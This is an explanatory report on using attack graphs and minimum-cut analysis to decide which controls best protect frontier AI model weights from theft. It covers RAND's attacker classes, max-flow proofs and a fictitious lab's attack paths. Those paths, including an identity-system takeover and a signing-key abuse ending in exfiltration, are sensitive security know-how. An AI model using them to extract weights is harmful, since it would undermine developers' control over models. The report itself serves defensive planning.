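# Choke-point and minimum-cut analysis for protecting AI model weights

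## Model weights, attack paths and attack graphs

Choke-point and minimum-cut analysis is a method for deciding which security controls to build first. An analyst maps the routes a thief could take to something valuable, looks for the places that many routes share (the choke points), and works out the cheapest set of places to block so that no route remains. Researchers developed the method for ordinary computer networks. This report applies it to a newer target, the weights of a frontier AI model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time).

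Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up an AI model. They are stored as computer files, which anyone with access can copy. Anyone who has a copy can run the model.

### What a thief gains

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model, collecting the data and doing the research that came before it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The gap between training and running costs does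 not depend on the exact 2024 prices.

Once an outsider has the weights on their own machine, the developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply to that copy, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Weights are easier to guard than a laboratory's other secrets. They run to terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the full weights. But a developer can't keep the weights locked away, because they have to be used. RAND listed five settings in which they need protection: training, research, the company's own use, the public service that answers customers' queries, and copies that run on another organization's premises.

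### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Less familiar ones include bribery, placing a spy among the job candidates, and military takeover. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The researchers included most vectors because there was evidence of their successful use in the real world. They also included some that experts thought nascent but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

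The threat from an attack vector depends on who might use it. RAND therefore defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC), and for each class a security level (SL), the protection a system would need against that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting research know-how, reprints both scales.

| Attacker class | Upper limit of one operation | Typical members | Matching level |
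|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers on opportunistic jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money and far better access | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
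| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Each level has a benchmark, which lists the concrete measures that RAND considered the likely minimum and includes everything in the benchmarks below it. RAND made weaker claims for the higher levels. It said that a system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, but for SL5 it said only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 because some of the equipment did not exist.

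AI laboratories appear to be near the middle of the scale. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the claim. If the report is right, both companies would need to rise at least two levels before they could expect to stop attacks by the strongest states.

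Security teams can't do all of that work at once, because staff are scarce, costs rise steeply from one level to the next, and the more demanding measures can take years. RAND generally advises getting one level working properly before starting on the next, which helps a team choose a level but not the first project within it. The interviews didn't settle that choice either, because the experts agreed more readily on which measures belonged in each benchmark than on which of them improved security most.

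### What a list leaves out

Part of the difficulty comes from using a list. Each entry is a single technique, but a real intrusion typically chains several, often from different categories, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that a vector-by-vector assessment does not capture attackers' ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together."

RAND's scores make the order of events even harder to recover. The experts rated each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, and counted a vector as successful if it directly helped the theft, even as one part of a longer chain. They also considered whether the attacker could carry out other attacks that had to come first. So a high score for, say, expanding a low-level login into an administrator's may depend on an earlier break-in, and readers can't tell from the score which one.

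The omission matters because low-risk weaknesses can be dangerous in combination. Microsoft (2017) published a small example in which an attacker reaches highly sensitive data by using two low-risk weaknesses, one on a web server and one on a database server. A team that fixes weaknesses in order of score, highest first, would get to both late.

RAND argued that defenses have to cover the whole range of attack vectors, since distinct vectors can be independent paths to the weights. Excellent protection of the main copy does little good if a forgotten, less secure copy exists elsewhere. This is surely correct for vectors whose paths never meet. But phishing and password cracking both give the attacker a working login. If every such login has to pass through one further system before it is any use, a strong control on that system deals with both, without a separate defense for each. Whether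 two vectors meet depends on how a particular laboratory has connected its machines and accounts, and no general list of vectors contains that information.

### Steps, paths and graphs

An attack step is one action that gives an attacker access they did not have before. An attack path is a sequence of attack steps from a starting point to possession of the weights. An attack graph is a diagram of assets or states connected by attack steps. It includes every attack path its makers know of.

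*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) describes a short chain of this kind. The attacker exploits a flaw in a file-transfer program to overwrite the file that lists the computers a machine trusts. The attacker can then log in to that machine remotely and use it to attack the next one. Each action is unremarkable, but the later ones are impossible without the earlier ones.

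An attack path can also run through people's ordinary working habits. The example in Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* starts with a server that hundreds of employees log in to. An attacker who controls it can collect their credentials over time. Two of those employees administer two other machines, where the attacker finds the credentials of two more people, both of whom administer the company's most valuable system. An inventory might list each machine correctly without showing that the shared server leads to that system.

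Many attack steps do not lead to the model weights. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to misuse by a handful of contractors at data-labeling vendors. A flaw had let them obtain an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. They used it to run models unrelated to their assignments, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Nobody took weights or broke into the core networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors' unauthorized access was an attack step, but they did not complete a path to the weights.

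### How analysts build the graph

Red teams, specialists who play the attacker, drew the earliest attack graphs by hand. This was slow and error-prone, especially for large networks, according to *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015), and researchers began to automate it in the late 1990s. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (2019) describes MulVAL as the first tool to automate the whole process. MulVAL takes its inputs from public databases of software flaws and from scanners that check which of those flaws are present on a company's machines.

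A tool needs a map of which machines can communicate, besides the flaws. It also needs a description of the conditions each exploit requires and the access it gives the attacker. The procedure of Ammann and colleagues starts with what the attacker has at the outset. It finds every exploit whose conditions are met and adds the resulting access to what the attacker has. Because the new access may make more exploits possible, it repeats these steps until a round adds nothing. It then works backward from the goal to find the exploits that could help the attacker reach it.

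This procedure assumes monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses access by gaining more and so never has to backtrack. Ammann and colleagues admit exceptions but argue that most real attacks fit the assumption well enough. The assumption allows a much smaller graph. Many earlier graphs had a separate point for every possible state of the whole network, and the number of states grows quickly. One test from that period, with only five machines and eight exploits, produced a graph with 5,948 points and 68,364 connections. Ammann and colleagues calculated that their representation would need at most 229 points for the same problem, because it records each fact about the network once.

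Automated tools find only some of the threats to model weights. A scanner can find outdated software, but it won't find an engineer who is open to bribery or a contractor with more access than the contract requires, so an analyst has to add attack steps that involve such people by hand. Even the map of machines may be wrong, and *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) calls accurate mapping of large organizations an open problem.

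### A laboratory with seven assets

The small example below uses a fictitious laboratory and illustrative costs, in arbitrary units that combine money and staff time. In the example, "securing" an asset means blocking every attack path through it, which real controls rarely do.

| Asset | What it does | Cost of securing it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer laptop | Gives an engineer access to internal systems | 4 |
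| Vendor account | Lets an outside contractor log in | 2 |
| Build system | Turns source code into the programs that the servers run | 4 |
| Privileged identity system | Grants and checks administrator rights | 3 |
| Signing key | Marks programs as authorized, so that servers accept them | 2 |
| Weights server | Holds the weights and runs the model | 7 |
| Outbound link | Carries data from the weights server to the outside world | 6 |

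The laboratory's security team knows of four attack paths:

- laptop → privileged identity system → weights server → outbound link
- vendor account → privileged identity system → weights server → outbound link
- build system → signing key → weights server → outbound link
- laptop → build system → signing key → weights server → outbound link

On the two paths through the privileged identity system, the attacker takes over a laptop or a vendor account, uses it to get into the identity system, and grants themselves administrator rights over the weights server. The other two paths go through the build system and don't require administrator rights. The attacker gets into the build system either directly, perhaps by tampering with outside code that the laboratory uses, or through an engineer's laptop. They then use the signing key to approve a malicious program, which the weights server runs as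 if the laboratory had written it. All four paths end in exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the owner's systems), in which the attacker reads the weights on the server and sends them over the outbound link.

The four paths contain 17 attack steps in total if each path is counted separately. The attack graph has only ten because it shows each shared step once. For instance, the step from the weights server to the outbound link belongs to all four paths but appears as one arrow.

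Securing all seven assets would cost 28. A team that can't afford that has to choose which assets to secure, and price alone is a poor basis for the choice. The vendor account and the signing key are the cheapest assets, at 2 each. Securing both closes three of the four paths, but the thief can still go from the laptop to the identity system and on to the weights.

The team needs a small set of controls, with the lowest total cost, so that every path has to pass at least one. This is called a minimum cut. With four paths, the team can find one by trial and error, and algorithms can find one in larger graphs. But the cut covers only the paths in the diagram. RAND assumed that there are attack vectors that security experts have yet to discover, and a laboratory can just as easily overlook a connection it made itself. The team therefore also needs to know whether a path missing from the diagram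 would have to pass one of the chosen controls.

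## Cuts and the minimum cut

A cut is a set of assets or attack steps that includes at least one member of every attack path in the graph. If the example laboratory's security team secures every member of a cut, the thief has no known route left. The outbound link is a cut by itself, because all four paths use it. The privileged identity system and the signing key together form another, because two paths pass through the identity system and the other two pass through the key.

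Adding an asset to a cut always produces another cut, so the useful cuts are those that stop being cuts if any asset is removed. The example has six of these. Their costs, like all the laboratory calculations that follow, are illustrative.

| Cut | Number of assets | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system, signing key | 2 | 5 |
| Outbound link | 1 | 6 |
| Weights server | 1 | 7 |
| Identity system, build system | 2 | 7 |
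| Laptop, vendor account, signing key | 3 | 8 |
| Laptop, vendor account, build system | 3 | 10 |

A cut is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being a cut. All six cuts in the table are minimal, but only the pair at the top, which has the lowest total cost, is a minimum cut. When all costs are equal, a minimum cut is one with the fewest members. In *Maximal Flow Through a Network*, written in the 1950s, the mathematicians Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson called any blocking set a "disconnecting set" and used "cut" only for the minimal ones.

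### Cutting steps and cutting assets

Some controls block a single attack step. A firewall rule might stop laptops from connecting to the build system, for example, while leaving both in use. For cuts made of steps, textbooks usually start by dividing the points of the graph into two groups: S, which contains the attacker's starting point, and T, which contains the goal. The cost of the cut is the sum of the costs of all steps that lead from S to T:

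cost(S, T) = sum of c(u → v), for every u in S and v in T

Here c(u → v) is the cost of blocking the step from u to v. Steps that lead back from T to S don't count. In a security graph, S is the part of the network that the attacker can still reach.

This definition is almost equivalent to the one based on paths. If a set of blocked steps closes every path, it must include every step out of S, where S is everything the attacker can still reach. Otherwise, the attacker could reach more. Blocking the steps out of S is therefore enough, and the team can drop any others from the set. The textbook chapter *Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts* leaves the proof as an exercise.

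Many controls protect a whole asset, but the standard algorithms cut individual steps. *Applications of Flows and Cuts* describes a conversion that Ford and Fulkerson proposed in 1962. The analyst splits each asset into an entrance and an exit, joined by one internal step. Steps into the asset lead to the entrance, and steps out of it begin at the exit. The internal step has the cost of securing the asset. Every path through the asset uses that step, so cutting it is the same as securing the asset.

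The ordinary attack steps keep their own costs. If the team cannot block these steps individually, the analyst sets their costs too high for a cheapest cut to include them. In the example, any cost above 28 is enough, because securing all seven assets costs 28. After the split, the example has 16 points: two for each asset, a starting point and a finish beyond the outbound link. It has 18 connections: the seven internal steps, the ten attack steps and one from the outbound link to the finish.

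### Proving that nothing cheaper exists

Seven assets form 128 possible sets, which a computer can check one by one, but fifty form more than a quadrillion. To be sure it has found the minimum cut in a larger graph, a team needs a proof that doesn't require checking every set.

When every asset costs the same, a defender can prove that a cut is minimum by finding as many non-overlapping paths as the cut has assets. Karl Menger showed in 1927 that if the start and finish aren't directly connected, the smallest number of points whose removal separates them equals the largest number of paths between them that share no intermediate point. The same is true of steps, if the paths share no step. Half of the theorem is easy to see, because a defender facing five such paths needs at least five blocks, one for each. The harder half is that the defender never needs more blocks than the largest number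 of such paths.

In the example, all four paths share the weights server, so securing that one asset blocks them all. If the laboratory could secure neither the server nor the outbound link, the smallest cut would have two members, because the route from the vendor account through the identity system and the route from the build system through the signing key share no other asset.

The corresponding theorem for links of unequal capacity came out of military planning. In the mid-1950s Theodore Harris, a researcher for the US Air Force, and Frank Ross, a retired general, studied the railways between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Their map had 44 regions and 105 links, each with a limited capacity. Essentially by trial and error, they worked out the most that trains could move into Eastern Europe. They also found the set of links with the least total capacity that would stop all of this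 traffic if destroyed, which they called "the bottleneck". The maximum traffic and the bottleneck's capacity were both 163,000 tons, according to the lecture notes *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts* (2005).

Ford and Fulkerson proved that the largest possible flow from a start to a finish equals the cost of the cheapest cut between them, a result known as the max-flow min-cut theorem. A flow assigns an amount to each step so that no step carries more than its capacity and whatever enters an intermediate point also leaves it. In the laboratory's graph, the capacity of an asset is the cost of securing it, rather than a number of bits, and the flow is purely a mathematical device for proving a lower limit on cost.

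A flow of five units illustrates how the proof works. Three units go from the laptop through the identity system, and two go from the build system through the signing key. All five then go through the weights server and the outbound link.

| Asset | Flow | Capacity (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 3 | 4 |
| Vendor account | 0 | 2 |
| Build system | 2 | 4 |
| Identity system | 3 | 3 |
| Signing key | 2 | 2 |
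| Weights server | 5 | 7 |
| Outbound link | 5 | 6 |

Each of the 5 units of flow follows an attack path, so it must pass through at least one member of any cut. No asset carries more than its capacity, so each member costs at least as much as the flow through it. Any cut must therefore cost at least 5. The identity system and the signing key together form a cut that costs exactly 5, so no cheaper cut exists. Anyone can check this by hand, without trusting the software that found the cut.

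The theorem still applies when a laboratory has several entry points and several copies of the weights, because the analyst can connect all the entry points to one start and all the copies to one finish. The theorem no longer holds if each source may supply only its own destination. Ford and Fulkerson gave a small example of such a network in which the minimum cut has a capacity of 4 but the largest flow is only 3. An analyst who wanted only to keep contractors from one copy and employees from another could run into this problem.

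### The augmenting-path algorithm

It remains to show that a flow large enough to match the cheapest cut always exists. Ford and Fulkerson's augmenting-path algorithm finds the flow and the cut together:

1. Begin with no flow.
2. Search for a route from start to finish on which every connection has room for more flow. The route may also run backward along a connection that already carries flow, which cancels some of it.
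3. Send as much along the route as its tightest connection allows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds no route.
5. List every point that the last search reached. The connections that lead out of this group form a minimum cut.

Step 5 works because every connection leading out of the group is full and every connection leading back in is empty. Otherwise, the search would have continued along an outgoing connection with room left, or backward along an incoming connection that carried flow. The flow across the boundary therefore equals the total cost of the outgoing connections. No flow can exceed the cost of a cut, so when the two are equal, the flow is the largest possible and the cut is the cheapest possible.

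The example takes three rounds if the search happens to begin with the longest path:

- Laptop → build system → signing key → weights server → outbound link. The signing key limits the flow to 2.
- Laptop → identity system → weights server → outbound link. The laptop has 2 of its 4 units left, so the flow is 2.
- Vendor account → identity system → weights server → outbound link. The identity system has room for 1 more.

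The total is 5, and the next search fails. It gets through the vendor account and the build system but can't pass the identity system or the signing key, which are both full, so these two assets are the cut.

The laptop is also full, but it isn't in the cut. The search reaches the identity system's entrance through the vendor account, then follows the flow from the laptop backward to the laptop's exit. The search can reach both halves of the laptop, so the boundary doesn't pass between them. A team that secured every full asset would spend 4 more than necessary.

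Sometimes the algorithm can't finish without a backward move. Suppose the laboratory closes the vendor account. After the first two rounds, the total is 4, the laptop is full, and the identity system has room for one more unit, but no forward route can deliver it. The search then enters the build system from outside, runs backward along the step from the laptop to the build system, and continues from the laptop to the identity system. One unit that used to reach the build system through the laptop now enters it directly. This frees the laptop to send a unit to the identity system, which raises the total to 5. Without the backward move, the algorithm would have stopped at 4 and found no cut of that size.

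If all costs are whole numbers, each round adds at least 1 to the flow, so the algorithm must stop. But it can be slow when the numbers are large. Jack Edmonds and Richard Karp pointed out a four-point network in which an unlucky choice of routes adds only one unit per round, however large the total. They fixed this by always taking the route with the fewest connections. The number of rounds then can't exceed half the product of the number of points and the number of connections, whatever the costs. *Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts* describes a six-point network with an irrational capacity on which the original algorithm can run forever. A security team can avoid this by rounding its costs to whole units, which are probably as precise as its estimates.

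The algorithm also proves the harder half of Menger's theorem. If every asset has a capacity of 1, each asset ends up carrying either one unit or nothing, because the algorithm adds whole units. The flow therefore consists of paths that share no asset, and there are as many paths as there are assets in the cut. Dantzig and Fulkerson (1955), in *On the Max Flow Min Cut Theorem of Networks*, instead derived both theorems from the duality theorem of linear programming, which pairs a maximization problem with a minimization problem that has the same optimal value.

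This analysis assumes that each attack step needs only one earlier foothold. Steps that need several conditions to hold at once require a different kind of graph, in which finding the minimum cut can be much harder.

### How far the choice depends on cost estimates

The laboratory's cheapest cut consists of two assets, the identity system and the signing key, which together cost 5 to secure. The team prefers this pair only because it costs the least. If it wanted to secure the fewest assets, it would choose either the outbound link, which costs 6, or the weights server, which costs 7.

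The outbound link becomes the cheapest cut if an engineer finds a way to secure it for less than 5, or if it still costs 6 but the work on the pair runs more than 20 percent over its estimate. Overruns of that size are not rare, so the best choice could easily change during the work.

Some of the other estimates matter much less. The build system would affect the choice only if its cost fell from 4 to below 2, and the laptop only if its cost fell from 4 to below 1. The vendor account would not affect the choice even if it were free to secure. The team should therefore spend its time improving the estimates for the link, the identity system and the signing key.

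Rough costs are common in practice. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimum-cost cut to stop faulty output from spreading among AI agents that work together. Its software splits points in two, as described above, and looks for the lowest-cost set of actions that separates the affected agents from anything they could damage. The cost of each action is a "heuristic proxy" for the healthy work it would interrupt. The paper points out that safety doesn't depend on these costs. Wrong costs may make the system stop more healthy work than necessary, but the chosen actions still form a cut. Similarly, bad estimates might lead the laboratory to choose a cut with a cost of 6 when one with a cost of 5 was available, but it would still close all four known paths. An error in the graph itself, however, could leave a path open.

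### When several cuts tie

If securing the outbound link cost exactly 5, the laboratory would have two minimum cuts. Larger graphs can have far more. *On the structure of all minimum cuts in a network and applications* (Picard and Queyranne, 1979) describes a network in which every intermediate point has one connection from the start and one to the finish, all at the same cost. A defender can cut either connection at each intermediate point, so a network with n points in total has 2^(n−2) minimum cuts, which is more than a million when there are 20 intermediate points.

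One maximum flow is enough to find every minimum cut. Picard and Queyranne proved that a group of points containing the start but not the finish defines a minimum cut exactly when every connection leading out of the group is full and every connection leading into it carries no flow. An analyst can list these groups without computing another flow, although the list may be very long.

Cost can't break a tie between minimum cuts. Picard and Queyranne quote a 1977 project-scheduling paper's conclusion about the same difficulty, that "a decision based on other than cost must be rendered". *Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts* suggests choosing the cut with the fewest members. If costs are whole numbers, an analyst can build this preference into the calculation by multiplying every cost by a large number and adding 1 to each result. In the seven-asset example, 8 is large enough. If the link cost 5, the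 same as the pair's total, its adjusted cost would be 41 against the pair's 42, and the algorithm would choose the link.

It is also reasonable to choose between minimum cuts by their position. Given two different minimum cuts, the points the attacker can still reach under both define a minimum cut, and so do the points the attacker can reach under at least one. One minimum cut is therefore closest to the attacker's starting point, and one is closest to the weights. A cut near the start keeps intruders out of more of the network. A team that doubts its list of entry points might prefer the one near the weights, since a thief who finds a new way into an outer system would still have to get past it.

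### When the budget is too small for any cut

If the team has only 4 to spend, some path will remain open whatever the team buys, because every cut costs at least 5. The team then has to aim for partial separation and decide how to measure it.

If the measure is the number of closed paths, the best purchase is securing the vendor account and the signing key, which together cost 4 and close three of the four paths. But to close the last path later, the team would still have to secure the identity system for 3, bringing the total to 7. It could instead secure the identity system now for 3 and the signing key next year for 2. That closes only two paths this year but reduces the total to 5. A team that expects more money should probably buy part of a minimum cut, unless it thinks a thief is especially likely to use the extra open path this year.

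When all steps cost the same to block, blocking steps from a minimum cut is provably the best way to reduce the cost of the remaining cut. Blocking any one step lowers the maximum flow by at most 1, and blocking a step from a minimum cut lowers it by exactly 1. Unequal costs make the problem harder, because the most useful purchases may not add up exactly to the budget.

*Ranks and Partial Cuts in Forward Hypergraphs* (Sawilla, 2011), written for Canada's defense research agency, studies a more general version. Sawilla scored each point in an attack graph by its importance to the attacker and assigned a cost to each weakness or setting that the defender could change. One change can also make other points useless to the attacker, who can no longer reach them or get anywhere from them. Sawilla looked for the set of changes within the defender's budget that removed the highest total score, including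 the scores of points made useless. Only the changes themselves disrupt legitimate users. In the example, securing the identity system makes the vendor account a dead end for a thief, but the contractor can still use it.

Two changes together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. Securing the identity system denies the thief two assets, the system itself and the vendor account. Securing the signing key also denies two, the key and the build system. Securing both denies all seven, because no path remains. A team that judges each project separately will undervalue both. Sawilla showed that his version of the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. His exact algorithm tries every combination the budget allows, of which there may be 2^n for n possible changes. He also wrote a faster algorithm that follows the most promising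 change at each stage but may miss the best answer.

The value of a partial cut also depends on who is attacking. With the vendor account and the signing key secured, a criminal who has bought a contractor's password can't get to the weights. A state-backed group with a hundred specialists and a year to work will go after an engineer's laptop instead, so the partial cut may do little more than delay them.

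### The other meaning of "cut set"

In safety engineering, the similar term "minimal cut set" has almost the opposite meaning. It comes from fault-tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure, such as the loss of a reactor's cooling, and work down to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. A minimal cut set is a combination that causes the failure but would no longer do so if any event were removed. If the failure is the theft of model weights, a minimal cut set is a combination of events that lets the attacker succeed.

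If each event is the thief's takeover of one asset, the example laboratory has three minimal cut sets in this sense, one for the assets on each of the first three attack paths. The fourth path doesn't qualify because a thief who controls the build system doesn't need the laptop. Fault-tree analysts call the defender's barrier a "minimal path set", meaning a set of events, none of them superfluous, whose absence guarantees that the failure won't happen. The six cuts in the table at the start are the laboratory's minimal path sets.

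A team that confused the two and treated the laptop's recipe as a list of things to secure would spend 20 on the laptop, the identity system, the weights server and the outbound link, when 5 would have been enough. In a network whose paths didn't overlap, the same approach would close only one path.

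## Steps with several conditions and controls that block several steps

The max-flow calculation assumes that an attacker needs only one earlier foothold for each step and that the defender pays for each asset separately. Both assumptions often fail. If a laboratory encrypts its weights, a thief may need both an administrator role and a decryption key to use the files. One control can also protect several systems, usually for less than separate controls would cost. Either complication can make the cheapest defense much harder to compute.

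### One control for two assets

Suppose the example laboratory introduces two-person approval, so that a second employee must confirm every new administrator role and every use of the signing key. Because the team builds the approval software and trains the staff only once, the control costs 4 (again an illustrative figure), while securing the identity system and the signing key separately costs 5. All four known paths pass through one of those two assets, so approval closes them all for less than any cut in the earlier table.

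The earlier proof that no cut costs less than 5 assumed that the team must spend at least 3 on the identity system and at least 2 more on the key. With approval, the team covers both for 4, so the proof no longer holds.

Putting the new price into the graph doesn't solve the problem, because the max-flow algorithm needs a separate capacity for each asset. If each asset gets a capacity of 4, the algorithm prices the pair at 8 and chooses the outbound link for 6. If each gets 2, the pair has the right price, but the identity system on its own looks cheaper than it is. That does no harm in this laboratory. But if the build system cost 1.5 to secure instead of 4, the algorithm would choose the identity system and the build system for an apparent 3.5, when securing them would actually cost 4.5, which is more than approval costs.

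With one shared control, the team can run the algorithm twice. In the first run, it buys approval for 4 and sets the cost of the two protected assets to zero, so the total is 4. In the second, it leaves out approval and the total is 5. Each additional shared control doubles the number of runs, so 20 shared controls would require more than a million.

### Critical sets and hitting sets

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) studies the problem in terms of attack types. Each connection in the graph is labeled with an attack type, and many connections can have the same label. A defender who removes an attack type, perhaps by patching a program on every machine, removes every connection with that label. A critical set is a set of attack types that includes at least one from every attack path, so removing the whole set blocks every path. A minimum critical set is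 a critical set with the fewest attack types.

An analyst can check a proposed set of controls in time proportional to the size of the graph, by deleting the connections those controls block and testing whether the attacker can still reach the goal. Finding the smallest set that works is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

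Jha and colleagues showed that the problem is equivalent to minimum hitting set, which asks for the fewest elements such that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them. To turn an attack graph into a hitting-set problem, the analyst makes a set of the attack types used on each path. To turn a hitting-set problem into an attack graph, the analyst draws a separate chain from start to goal for each set and labels the steps with the set's elements. The list of sets can be far longer than the graph. If an attacker can use or skip each of 20 attacks, a graph with a few dozen connections produces more than a million sets.

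The max-flow min-cut theorem also fails when the same attack type appears on more than one path. Suppose there are three paths, which use attack types A and B, B and C, and A and C, and each type costs 1 to remove. If each type can carry at most one unit in total, the largest total flow is 1.5, with half a unit on each path. But removing any one type leaves a path open, so the defender has to remove two types, at a cost of 2.

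The test network of Jha and colleagues had two machines behind a firewall. The intruder started outside and wanted administrator rights on the machine with the database. Four attacks were available:

- a flaw in the login program sshd that gives administrator rights at once
- the file-transfer attack described earlier, which makes a machine trust others
- a remote login that exploits this trust
- a local flaw that turns an ordinary account into an administrator's

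The database machine did not run sshd, so the intruder did not need the sshd attack but needed each of the other three. Removing any one of those three therefore stops the intruder, so each is a minimum critical set by itself. Without the sshd attack, the intruder could still succeed but could not avoid detection, because the intrusion detection system monitored traffic from outside but not traffic between the two machines.

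An expanded version, with two more machines and four more attacks, produced the graph with 68,364 connections mentioned earlier. A computer can still check every set of attack types, because eight types form only 256 sets. The difficulty depends much more on how many separate things the defender can remove than on how many connections the graph has.

A single measure that defenders buy may remove several attack types. Jha and colleagues suggest first finding a small critical set of attacks, then finding a small set of measures that removes them, which is another hitting-set problem. This two-stage method can miss a cheaper option. In the example laboratory, the smallest set of assets that closes every path is a single asset, either the outbound link or the weights server. Securing either one costs at least 6, and a team that chose one first would never consider the two assets that approval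 secures for 4. It is safer to list the paths that each control closes and solve the problem once.

### The greedy algorithm

Since an exact answer may take too long to compute, Jha and colleagues also offer a greedy algorithm. In each round, it picks the attack type that appears in the most remaining sets and deletes every connection of that type, stopping when no path is left. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing also approximate the answer. They restate the hitting-set problem as set cover, the search for the fewest attack types that together cover all the paths, and apply standard approximation algorithms.

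The greedy algorithm can choose more steps than necessary even when there are only six paths. Suppose step A is on paths 1 to 3, step B is on paths 4 to 6, and step C is on paths 2 to 5. The algorithm chooses C first because it closes four paths. Paths 1 and 6 remain, and closing them requires both A and B. The algorithm therefore chooses three steps, although A and B alone would close all six paths.

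A team could catch this error by testing whether it can drop any of the chosen steps, since C is unnecessary once A and B are in the set, but the test doesn't always help. Suppose there are 14 paths, with A on seven of them and B on the other seven. C is on eight paths, four from each group. D is on four of the remaining six, two from each group, and E is on the last two. The greedy algorithm takes C, D and E, and the team can't drop any of them because they have no path in common. If the pattern continues to 1,022 paths, the algorithm takes nine steps when two would be enough.

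There is a limit to how bad the result can be. The greedy set has at most H(d) times as many members as the smallest one, where d is the largest number of sets in which any one attack type appears and H(d) is the harmonic number:

H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

In the six-path case, d is 4 and H(4) is about 2.08. The best set has two members, so the greedy set has at most four. H(d) grows slowly, to about 7.5 when d is 1,000 and about 14.4 when d is a million.

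The bound can be proved by dividing each pick equally among the paths it closes. When the algorithm picks a step that closes k open paths, each of those paths gets a share of 1/k, so the shares add up to the number of steps picked. If a step in the smallest critical set is on d paths, all d are open just before the algorithm closes the first of them. The algorithm could have picked that step, so the step it does pick must close at least d paths, and the first path's share is at most 1/d. By the same reasoning, the next path's share is at most 1/(d − 1), and so on up to 1 for the last. The shares of the d paths add up to at most H(d). Every path contains at least one step in the smallest set, so the total can't exceed H(d) times the number of steps in that set.

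When costs differ, the usual version picks the control with the lowest cost per newly closed path, and a corresponding bound applies to the total cost. In the example laboratory, approval and the signing key tie for the lowest, at 1 per path. If the algorithm picks the signing key first, it then adds the identity system, for a total cost of 5 instead of 4.

Counting the sets can be slow when there are many of them. Jha and colleagues state that it takes time proportional to the size of the graph if the graph has no loops and no path uses the same attack twice. They consider this reasonable because they treat the same exploit against two different machines as two attacks. But a patch that removes the exploit from every machine then blocks several attacks, which brings back the problem of shared controls.

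### Steps that need several conditions

Suppose the example laboratory encrypts its weights, and leave aside the paths through the build system. A thief now needs both an administrator role, which costs 3 to protect, and a decryption key, which costs 2. If an ordinary graph has one arrow from the role to the weights and another from the key, the max-flow algorithm treats them as alternative routes and selects both for protection, at a total cost of 5, although protecting the key alone would be enough and would cost 2.

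An AND/OR graph distinguishes points where the attacker needs only one of the incoming conditions (OR) from points where the attacker needs all of them (AND). The defender has to block every condition at an OR point but only one at an AND point. If no condition appears in more than one place, the analyst can easily calculate the cheapest defense by working from the start toward the goal, adding up the costs at each OR point and taking the lowest at each AND point.

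That calculation can be wrong when two parts of the graph depend on the same condition, because blocking it once helps in both parts. Finding a minimum cut in a general AND/OR graph is NP-complete. The graphs of Jha and colleagues don't need AND points, because each point describes the entire state of the network, including everything the attacker has so far.

### Fixing only what the defender controls

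Blocking a given set of steps may close every path in the graph, but the defender may have no way to block them. *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* (Noel, Jajodia and colleagues, 2003) therefore looks for the minimum-cost set of initial conditions to change. Initial conditions, such as a running service or an open connection, hold before the attack begins, while intermediate conditions, such as an account on a second machine, result from the attacker's actions. According to the summary in *Optimal Security Hardening Using Multi-objective Optimization on Attack Tree Models of Networks* (Dewri, Poolsappasit and colleagues, 2007), the method is restricted to initial conditions because only these are strictly under the defender's control. An attacker may be able to bypass a fix at an inner step by taking a different path.

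A patent by Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2015), *Methods and systems for determining hardening strategies*, contains an example with three machines. The attacker controls machine 0 and wants administrator rights on machine 2. Every path includes a remote login to machine 2, either from machine 0 or from machine 1, so blocking both logins would be a cut. But an administrator cannot directly switch off the login from machine 1, because it becomes possible as soon as the attacker has an account on machine 1 and has made machine 2 trust machine 1.

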